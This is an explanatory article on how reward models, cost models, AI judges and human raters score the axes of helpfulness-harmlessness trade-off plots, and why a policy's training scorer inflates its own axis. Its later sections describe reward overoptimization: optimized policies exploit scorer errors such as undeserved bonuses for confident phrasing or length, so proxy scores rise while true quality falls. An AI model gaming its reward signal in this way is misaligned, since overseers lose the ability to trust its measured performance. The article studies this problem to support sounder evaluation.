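# Reward-model scores and human judgments as axes of safety trade-off plots

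## What a safety trade-off plot shows and who supplies its scores

A safety trade-off plot compares language models on helpfulness, or how well a model does what its users ask, and harmlessness, or how reliably it avoids dangerous and abusive text. Each model appears as one point. Researchers use these plots to study safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, and to argue that one training method gives up less helpfulness than another for the same gain in safety. The two qualities conflict because a flat refusal is usually harmless but unhelpful. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained to score responses mainly for one quality did much worse than chance at picking the better response on the other.

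The models on a plot often start from the same parent model and differ only in later training. Researchers call each one a policy, meaning a language model viewed as a source of responses to prompts. The reference policy is the model before the training under study. To place a policy on the plot, a researcher collects its responses to a fixed set of prompts, uses a scorer to give each response a number on each axis, and averages the numbers for each axis.

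Suppose a laboratory trains three policies from a reference policy, one mainly for helpfulness, one mainly for harmlessness and one for an even mixture of the two. The averages below are invented, and higher is better on both axes.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Helpful | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Mixed | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Cautious | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Mixed is better than Reference on both axes. Every other pair involves a trade-off. Helpful gains on the first axis but loses on the second, and Cautious is slightly less helpful than even Reference. The trade-off front is the set of plotted policies that no other plotted policy beats on one axis without losing on the other. Here it consists of Helpful, Mixed and Cautious, with Reference behind it. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses the standard optimization term, Pareto front, for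 the trade-offs at which no objective can improve unless another gets worse. That definition covers everything a method could achieve, while a drawn front includes only policies that somebody trained and plotted, so adding a fifth policy could remove any of the three from the front.

Published fronts usually come from varying a single setting. Lee and colleagues train one model to follow a weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness stated in its prompt, then plot its results at eleven weightings, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model lists deer, ducks and elk at the helpfulness end, adds advice about licences in the middle, and declines to answer at the harmlessness end.

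### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry score

Most learned scorers begin with preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. The crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked people to rank four to nine responses for each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

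A reward model is a learned model that gives a response one number and learns to predict these choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin affect the adjustment most.

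Only the difference r(A) − r(B) enters the formula. If every reward rises by 5, every predicted choice stays the same, so the data cannot distinguish the two versions. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same preferences whenever they differ by a quantity that depends on the prompt alone, so the zero point can be different for every prompt. Researchers set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all compared items to sum to zero. A reward of zero means something different in each case, and a negative reward need not mean a bad response.

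A one-point gap in reward reflects both how much better a response is and how consistently the annotators chose. One point always multiplies the odds of preference by e, about 2.7, but only because the formula assumes a particular amount of noise in people's choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model, which requires setting the scale of the noise to 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) includes the noise as an explicit temperature, and multiplying the reward weights and temperature by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. A reward model fitted to careful annotators and another fitted to careless ones can therefore spread the same responses over very different ranges.

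Shifting or stretching an axis does not change which policies lie on the front, provided that every policy answered the same prompts. In that case, even an offset that depends on the prompt adds the same amount to each policy's average. Rescaling can still change the front's steepness and the area under it. If a method loses two points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness gained on raw reward scores, that ratio may not hold under a different reward model.

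A single number per response also cannot represent every pattern of preference. If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can fit those preferences. According to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), rewards can fit if and only if the log odds of preference sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. The same paper points out that a habitual liking for familiar formats or short answers can satisfy this condition. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a score measures helpfulness.

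### The cost model and its zero

Harm differs from helpfulness in one practical respect: people want to know whether a response is acceptable, as well as whether it is worse than another. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built a scorer for this purpose. Their cost model is a reward model for harm, in which a higher number means a more harmful response. Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe or unsafe, with "safe" reserved for responses that posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then compared responses in pairs. The loss for one pair uses both kinds of answer:

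loss = −log sigmoid(C(worse) − C(better)) − log sigmoid(s_worse × C(worse)) − log sigmoid(s_better × C(better))

Here C is the cost, "worse" is the more harmful of the two responses, and s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't change if a constant is added to every cost. The other two terms form a classification loss, which does change. For example, a safe response with a cost of 1 is on the wrong side of zero and has a classification loss of 1.31. Adding 5 to every cost would raise that loss to 6.00. Training therefore pushes the costs of safe responses below zero and those of unsafe responses above it.

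Dai and colleagues show that the classification term is itself a set of Bradley-Terry comparisons. They compare each response with an imagined one that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The probability that a response with cost C is more harmful than this borderline one is sigmoid(C), which is 88% for a cost of 2 and 12% for a cost of −2. Unlike the zero of a reward model, a cost of zero therefore has a meaning, though how accurately it marks the safety boundary depends on the labels and the fit.

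A negative cost marks a single response as safe, but a negative average does not mean that every response is safe. If nine responses each have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −1, even though one response in ten is unsafe. The harm rate, which is the share of a policy's responses that a stated scorer labels harmful on a stated prompt set, would be 10%. Dai and colleagues also constrain the average cost in training, because they found it impractical to guarantee safety for every possible response. If a plot has cost on its vertical axis, the sign must be reversed for higher points to mean safer.

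### Training and selecting policies with a scorer

Once a reward model exists, developers can train a policy against it by reinforcement learning. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the finished answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues started this loop from a model already trained on human-written demonstrations and used that model as their reference policy. To balance two qualities, Lee and colleagues score each answer with a weighted sum of rewards, while Dai and colleagues maximize reward subject to a limit on average cost, with a weight on harm that rises or falls during training. A scorer used to train a policy in this way is a training scorer for that policy. Training can run into overoptimization, where a higher training score no longer means a better response.

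Developers usually keep the policy near its starting point by penalizing the KL divergence, which measures how far its response distribution has moved from the reference policy's. The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the trained policy makes each of its responses ten times as probable as the reference policy did, the divergence is log 10, about 2.3. Training then maximizes average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. In the ideal solution they derive, each response's reference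 probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model's scores. Bai and colleagues used a β of 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty, while Lee and colleagues used 0.2.

Best-of-n sampling raises scores without changing any weights. The developer draws n responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest. Bai and colleagues, who call the method rejection sampling, most often drew 16. They describe the shift from keeping the top k of N samples as a KL divergence of log(N/k), which is about 2.8 for one response in 16. The scorer used for selection counts as a training scorer, because selection favours whatever it rates highly, including its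 errors. Selection can also be less visible. For one of their baselines, Ouyang and colleagues put an instruction in front of GPT-3's prompts. Two of them competed to write it, and the team chose the text that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

### From comparisons to Elo scores

A plot can do without a reward model altogether. A researcher shows people, or a judge (a general language model prompted to rate or compare responses), the answers of two policies to the same prompt and records the winner. Repeated over many prompts and pairs of policies, this gives a table of win rates. A fitting procedure then assigns each policy one number, its Elo score, a system borrowed from chess, so that differences between scores match the win rates as closely as possible:

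P(policy 1 preferred to policy 2) = 1/(1 + 10^(−difference/400))

The Elo difference is policy 1's score minus policy 2's. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 to 91%. People preferred the main model of Ouyang and colleagues to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 points. The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward-model score with about 174 Elo points, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Elo scores also have no fixed zero. Dai and colleagues fitted theirs from a starting value of 1200, then shifted the scale to put their untrained baseline at 1000.

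The conversion works for two single responses, but it can mislead when a plot shows a policy's average reward. Suppose one policy's answers score 10 reward points higher than another's on a tenth of the prompts and half a point lower on the rest. Its average reward is 0.55 higher, yet Bradley-Terry predicts that it wins only 44% of comparisons. The two policies would therefore rank in opposite orders on plots of average reward and Elo scores, even if the reward model predicted human choices perfectly. Anyone who compares a model-scored plot with a human-scored one should first put both in the same form, preferably win rates.

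### The four kinds of scorer

The scores on an axis can come from the learned model used to train the plotted policies, a different learned model, an AI judge, or people. Lee and colleagues draw their main fronts using the same frozen reward models for training and for the axes. Dai and colleagues plot rewards and costs from a "unified" pair of models, which were not used to train any of the policies but learned from preference data pooled across all the training rounds. They also report Elo scores based on judgments by GPT-4 and by human evaluators. The plot that opens Bai and colleagues' paper uses human preferences to measure both qualities.

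A scorer is held-out for a policy if it played no part in training or selecting that policy. Judges and human raters don't always qualify, because a judge's verdicts can serve as the training reward, and a developer can use human ratings to choose which version of a model to release.

Replacing one scorer with another can change which policies are on the front even when most of the ordering stays the same. In the example of four policies, suppose a reward model supplied the harmlessness scores, and human raters agree with its ordering except that they place Mixed just below Reference. No policy then beats Reference on both axes, so Reference joins the front. If the raters place Mixed below Helpful as well, Mixed, which had looked like the best compromise, is worse than Helpful on both axes and drops off the front. A reader therefore needs to know whether human scores would put the same policies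 on the front before trusting a model-scored plot.

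## Tracing whether the scorer on an axis was used in training

To find out whether a scorer is held-out, a reader has to compare two lists. One contains the scorers on the plot's axes, which authors normally name in the evaluation section. The other contains every model or group of people whose judgments shaped the plotted policies. Compiling it takes some searching, because a scorer can enter training in four ways:

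- It supplies rewards in reinforcement learning, or weights that make some training examples count more than others.
- It labels preference data, by choosing between responses or rating them.
- It filters responses, so that only the ones it rates highly reach the training set.
- It chooses among finished candidates, such as settings, prompts or checkpoints (copies of a policy saved at different points in training).

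Any scorer on both lists is a training scorer. The check has to cover the baselines too, since a plot can compare a new method trained on one reward model with baselines trained on another. Each reward model's exact version matters, as do its training data, labellers and base model. If authors do not explain how they chose their checkpoints, the entry should be "unknown" rather than "held-out".

In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a version of the language model Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness together, using a reinforcement learning method called GAPO. The rewards come from the reward model and cost model of Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF*, with the file names beaver-7b-v1.0-reward and beaver-7b-v1.0-cost. Li and colleagues use the same two models for evaluation, citing "consistency and comparability", so both axes of their front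 show scores from models used in training.

They also score responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset they did not use for fine-tuning. New prompts test whether a policy's gains extend beyond its training prompts, but a scorer used in training is still not held out.

Plotting a different statistic from the training scorer doesn't make an axis held-out. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) train with a reward model and a cost model. Their method, RePO, penalizes each response with a positive cost instead of limiting the average cost. They plot the average cost of a batch of responses and the number of unsafe responses in it over the course of training. The cost model also determines which responses count as unsafe, so both curves depend on the training scorer and the count isn't an independent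 check on the average.

### Direct preference methods

Some methods have no reward model to put on the list. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, adjusts a policy on preference pairs directly. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

Here π is the probability the trained policy gives a response, π_ref is the reference policy's probability, and β has the same role as in the KL penalty. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. If a labeller prefers response A to response B 88% of the time, the average loss on that pair is lowest when A's value of β log(π/π_ref) exceeds B's by 2, which is also the gap a reward model would learn from the same labels. The labels therefore define the reward even if no one trains a separate reward model. If a reward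 model or judge labelled the pairs and also supplies the scores on the axis, the plot measures the policy against its training target.

A separate team, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, built a longer chain on top of DPO. Their method, SIPO, addresses pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other more harmless. Such conflicts make up 54% of their safety data. The training runs as follows:

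1. DPO produces one policy for helpfulness and one for harmlessness from the dataset's preference labels.
2. Blends of the two policies write new responses to prompts with conflicting labels, criticize them and revise them.
3. Six policies, weighted from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, score the new responses through their DPO probabilities. A response survives only if it beats both of the original responses on every score. From 2,500 conflicting pairs, this left 2,102 responses.
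4. The policies train further on the surviving responses, and the team keeps the checkpoint that does best on validation data.

The SIPO team uses the beaver reward and cost models as the axes of the safety front and treats them as the ground truth. Neither model labelled the data or filtered the responses, so both appear to be held out for SIPO, even though they were training scorers for GAPO. Whether a scorer was used in training therefore has to be checked separately for each policy.

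There are two reasons to be less confident about SIPO's axes. Li and colleagues do not say which measure they used to choose the best checkpoint, so they may have selected the plotted policies using the beaver scores. The beaver models were also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference dataset that supplied SIPO's labels. This overlap is easy to miss from the dataset names in the main text, which are often less reliable than file names. The paper calls its training set BeaverTails-10K, but the download link in a footnote leads to PKU-SafeRLHF-10K.

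A judge's ratings can also be used as training labels. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, train policies without reward models or a reference policy. Their dataset, HelpSteer2, already contained ratings of each response for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and they used GPT-4o (the 13 May 2024 version) to add ratings for instruction following. During training, the prompt states a quality and the response's rating for it, and the policy learns to favour the chosen response over the rejected one.

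The same version of GPT-4o then judges the finished policies on three sets of test prompts. It also rates responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness and instruction following. With a 14-billion-parameter model, AMoPO wins 63.9% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, against 59.0% for the best rival. If that rival was trained only on HelpSteer2's own ratings, part of AMoPO's lead could come from training on the judge's ratings. Liu and colleagues are also inconsistent about which qualities the judge rated for training. In their description of the method, GPT-4 rates all three, but their experimental setup mentions GPT-4o only for instruction following. They don't plot harmlessness, but a safety study that used the same judge for training and evaluation would have the same problem.

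### Degrees of dependence

A scorer that was not used in training can still share many of the training scorer's errors, and which errors they share depends on how each was developed.

| Axis scorer | What it shares with the training scorer | Errors that can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights | Everything | All of them |
| A model retrained on the same data | Preference labels | Labelling mistakes and gaps in the data |
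| A model trained on different data from the same annotators | The annotators' habits and instructions | Consistent biases, such as a liking for long answers |
| A model trained on different data but from the same base model | What the base model learned beforehand | Blind spots, such as a language it reads poorly |
| A different judge with the same written rubric | The definition of a good or harmful response | Anything the rubric leaves out or describes badly |
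| Human raters | Possibly the rubric or the annotators | Whatever the rubric or the raters miss |

The order is only a rough guide. Two models from different companies may have learned from much the same text, and raters given the original annotators' instructions may repeat those annotators' mistakes. A scorer can also belong in several rows, such as a reward model retrained on the same labels from the same base model, which differs from the original only in training details. Dai and colleagues' unified reward and cost models, which were trained on pooled data, are closest to the second row.

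SIPO's filter shows that scorers can give conflicting results even when their training data overlap. Every surviving response had to beat both originals on the helpfulness scores that SIPO derived from its own policies. Yet on the beaver reward model, the survivors averaged 0.4 points lower than the original responses that the labels favoured for helpfulness, though they scored much higher on harmlessness. Axes based on the filtering scores would have shown a gain in helpfulness where the beaver model's scores showed a small loss. Retraining a scorer on the same data can therefore expose some errors, but not mistakes in the labels themselves.

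Using a different reward model from the one used in training is not enough to show that the score is independent of training. If both models learned from the same annotators, their agreement may only confirm that each learned those annotators' preferences. Agreement means more when the second scorer differs in data, base model and rubric.

### Classifying published fronts

For some fronts, readers have to infer whether the scorer was used in training. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) train five policies together to cover a wide range of trade-offs. The policies share most of one network but have separate output layers. During training, their method (HaM) weights the log probability of each example response by the response's scores from existing reward models. The safety task uses two reward models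 based on GPT-2-large, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

Mukherjee and colleagues then plot rewards on both axes without naming any other scorer, so they presumably reused the GPT-2 models. They divide 200 test prompts into clusters and plot a separate point for each policy on each cluster. A high point may therefore reflect an easy group of prompts, and readers could not use this front to rank whole policies even if the scorer were perfect.

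The table below classifies the axes of GAPO, SIPO and HaM, the judged comparisons of AMoPO and the training curves of RePO.

| Method | Training signal | Axis scorer | Second scorer | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO, Li and colleagues | Beaver reward and cost models | The same two models | GPT-4o, for individual policies but not for the front | Same weights |
| SIPO, Li and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K labels, with filtering by SIPO's own policies | Beaver reward and cost models | None | Overlapping data; role in choosing checkpoints unknown |
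| HaM, Mukherjee and colleagues | Two GPT-2-large reward models | Apparently the same two models | None named | Same weights, by inference |
| AMoPO, Liu and colleagues | HelpSteer2 ratings and GPT-4o ratings | GPT-4o, same version; no harmlessness axis | None in the main comparison | Same judge as labeller |
| RePO, Peng and colleagues | A reward model and a cost model | The cost model, on training batches | None on these curves | Same weights |

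None of the five uses human raters for the numbers classified here. Only GAPO reports a scorer from a clearly different source, and it does not apply that scorer to the front.

### What a plot with reused scorers can show

Researchers have sensible reasons to reuse a scorer. It costs less than human judgment. GAPO's main comparison covers eight policies and about 8,210 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, and having people judge the roughly 65,700 responses would be expensive. A reward model with fixed weights also gives the same response the same score every time, and another laboratory can download the model and check the numbers.

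Reusing the training scorers is also the right choice for testing whether a new algorithm is better at maximizing two given rewards, because they measure those rewards directly. A different scorer would mix the quality of the algorithm with the quality of the rewards, so an algorithm that maximized the rewards perfectly could still look poor if the reward models gave high scores to the wrong responses.

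GAPO's front is good evidence on this question. Li and colleagues compare a version of their method that accepts user preferences with two alternatives. One trains on a weighted sum of the rewards, and the other averages the weights of two specialist policies, one trained for each quality. On the beaver scores, every point from the averaging method falls behind the fronts of the other two. The weighted sum does slightly better than GAPO's variant when one quality gets 80% of the weight, and generally worse for more balanced preferences. These findings about optimization are valid even if the beaver models measure helpfulness and harm poorly, though they would then matter less to anyone choosing a model to deploy.

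Even as a test of optimization, such a plot can be unfair to a method with a different goal. Li and colleagues compared GAPO with Dai and colleagues' method, which limits the average cost. The policy trained with Dai and colleagues' method had a harmlessness score, or negative cost, of 1.83, barely above the starting policy's 1.78, while GAPO reached 7.92. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting policy was already close to the required level of safety, so the algorithm quickly reduced its weight on harm. GAPO does lower the cost further, but the comparison treats stopping at the limit as a worse result, even for a method designed to stop there.

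The same experiments show why a second scorer is useful. For each score, GAPO computes a gradient, the direction of adjustment that raises that score fastest. Before combining the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness, it divides each by its length (p = 1) or by the square of its length (p = 2). The two versions have close beaver scores. The average of helpfulness and harmlessness is 7.70 for p = 1 and 7.24 for p = 2 on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and 11.19 for p = 1 and 11.23 for p = 2 on HH-RLHF. But when GPT-4o compared each policy with the starting policy, p = 1 did much better than p = 2.

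The scorer may not be the only cause of that difference, because the prompts and the form of the scores also changed. GPT-4o judged helpfulness on 129 prompts from AlpacaEval and harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. Isolating the scorer's effect would have required GPT-4o's verdicts on the responses that the beaver models had already scored. Still, the result is a reason not to choose between two nearby points on a front by the training scorer alone.

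### Graders in developers' system cards

The same questions apply to a system card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model. A card may give a harm rate on dangerous requests and an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declined. The two rates place the model on a safety trade-off plot. In system cards, the scorer that decides which responses are harmful and which are refusals, whether human or automated, is often called a grader.

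To place a grader in the table of dependence, a reader needs to know its name and version, the rubric it followed, and whether the developer also used the grader or its labels in training. The term "automated grader" provides none of these details. If the developer trained the model with one judge and graded it with another, but gave both the same safety policy as a rubric, the harm rate belongs in the row for a shared rubric. That rate can show whether the model follows the policy, but not whether it causes harms that the policy overlooks.

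Human validation of the grader should be recorded separately, because small grading errors can distort low harm rates. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a model that never produces a harmful response will have a reported harm rate of 1%. A useful record includes how many responses people checked, how the developer chose them, which model wrote them, and how often people agreed with the grader, separately for harmful and harmless responses. The model matters because a grader that agreed with people about an older model's responses may do worse on a new model's, particularly if the new model was trained against that grader.

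## Why optimization inflates the training scorer's axis

A training scorer tends to overrate the policies it helped to produce, even if it is unbiased on ordinary responses. Suppose it gives each response

score = quality + error

where quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer uses best-of-n sampling to keep the highest-scoring of 16 responses. The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the average score of the kept response at 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that. The true gain in quality is 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error.

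A perfect scorer would have raised quality by 1.77. The error therefore does damage twice, by making the policy worse than it could have been and by making it look better than it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normal quality and error with means of zero:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

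The same rule is a reasonable first guess for reinforcement learning, though a policy can only learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern. For example, if the scorer gives an undeserved bonus for confident phrasing, the policy can learn to sound confident on every prompt. Testing on new prompts does not remove the inflation, because confident phrasing earns the same bonus there.

### The effect on two axes

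The two scorers on a safety plot are rarely equally accurate. Suppose true helpfulness and true harmlessness are independent and each have a variance of 1, while the error variance is 0.25 for the helpfulness score and 1 for the harmlessness score. The developer makes three policies by keeping the best of 16 responses according to the helpfulness score, the harmlessness score or their sum.

| Selected by | Scored helpfulness | Scored harmlessness | True helpfulness | True harmlessness |
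|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 1.97 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Sum of both | 1.22 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Harmlessness score | 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.25 |

Error makes up 20% of the apparent gain at the helpful end of the front and 50% at the harmless end, so it changes the front's shape as well as its size. Selection improves helpfulness more than harmlessness, but the scored plot shows the opposite. The noisier scorer produces the longer axis because its scores are more spread out, which puts the highest of 16 further from the average. The policy selected by the sum improves equally on both, but looks much more harmless than helpful on the plot.

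All three policies stay on the front, since each axis shrinks by a constant factor. This no longer holds once the plot includes a policy that was trained differently. Suppose a fourth policy learned from human-written refusals, without either scorer, and its true gain in harmlessness is 1.5. The scorer's errors on its responses average zero, so the policy scores about 1.5 and appears far below the harmlessness-selected policy at 2.50, even though it is safer. A plot that compares a new method with baselines can have this error whenever only the new method used the axis scorer in training.

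### When true quality falls

In the normal model, more selection always brings some improvement, even if the score overstates it. Overoptimization is worse, because true quality falls while the score keeps rising. This requires the score's errors to be concentrated on particular bad responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt, one of them rare. The score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, and the rare response has a lot of that feature.

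| Response | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The scorer looks sound on ordinary samples because it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third, bad response seldom appears. Average quality rises from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 for the best of four, mostly because the good response displaces the mediocre one. But the scorer picks the bad response whenever it appears, and larger samples are more likely to contain it. Average quality falls to 0.76 for the best of 16 and 0.47 for the best of 100, which is much worse than a single draw. The average score keeps rising throughout, from 0.55 for a single draw to 0.64 for the best of 100.

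Optimization does not always raise true reward at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example with five responses. When the scorer overrates rare, poor responses, selection raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 before lowering it towards 0.10. If the scorer's largest error is instead on a response that is already common, true reward declines from the start, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by optimizing gently.

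Smaller errors can also affect a plot. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad response can slow training even if its score is too low for training to favor it in the end. If it scores above the policy's current average, training may first make it more common, and the policy can stall there. A policy may therefore be low on both axes because it stalled in training, in which case readers can infer little from its position about the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

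### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

To find out how far true quality falls in practice, a researcher needs ratings of many policies at many stages of optimization, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a gold reward model, a large reward model that stands in for human judgment in a controlled experiment. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human preferences, and proceeded as follows:

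1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10% were for validation.
2. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learned from these comparisons. They ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. The team optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, or in some runs 6 billion, against one proxy at a time. They used best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.
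4. Both the proxy and the gold model scored the results.

Gold scores rose at first and then fell in both cases. Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n they calculate the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for n = 16. The fitted curves for the gain in gold score are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

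with different values of a and b for each method and proxy.

The square root arises because shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ upwards by δ produces a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²), so a divergence of K allows a gain of σ√(2K). In the earlier example where quality and error both had a variance of 1, the score would rise by 2d and quality by d. Pure shrinkage therefore gives a straight line with b = 0. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between a and the proxy's slope as shrinkage, and attribute b mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

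The best-of-n gain peaks where its derivative, a − 2bd, equals zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b log d − b, so the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times that distance. Past the peak, the reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually than the best-of-n curve and reaches zero at e times the peak distance.

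Gao and colleagues report their fitted coefficients only in graphs, so the numbers below are invented. The coefficients for best-of-n are a = 1 and b = 0.2, and the proxy's score is assumed to rise by 1.5 per unit of d.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gain in proxy score | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 2.03 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 3.20 | 1.22 |
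| 1,408 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.74 | 1.16 |

With 16 samples, the real gain is already 79% of its maximum. Between 16 and 60,000 samples, the proxy score more than doubles, but gold quality improves by less than a fifth. If a plot used the proxy score for its axis, the last policy would look clearly better than the one before it, although it is slightly worse. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.79.

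Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not expect it to hold for very small amounts of training. Neither formula fits the proxy scores well, which makes it hard to infer true quality from an axis of proxy scores.

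The curves are also averages over many prompts, so a few examples from a paper's appendix can't show whether a policy is past its peak. Gao and colleagues print the answers that one proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its top answer out of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. Its top answer out of 30,000, which was about potholes, had the highest gold score of all.

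Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

Two of the results suggest that reporting KL divergence may not make a training-scored plot fair. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization. Adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so a plot scored by the proxy would make the penalty look beneficial. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

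The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods also deteriorate at high KL divergence. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' formula. If a and b stay the same and distances add across rounds, splitting a run into k rounds adds b d log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

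### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence allowed from the reference policy. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit.

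They derive this from a model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. The true gain of any policy that learns from the comparisons is then at most

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K is the normal-shift formula again. The other part comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of those are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows no faster than σ√(2 log m). Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of the limit, so the limit can't be lowered by more than that factor.

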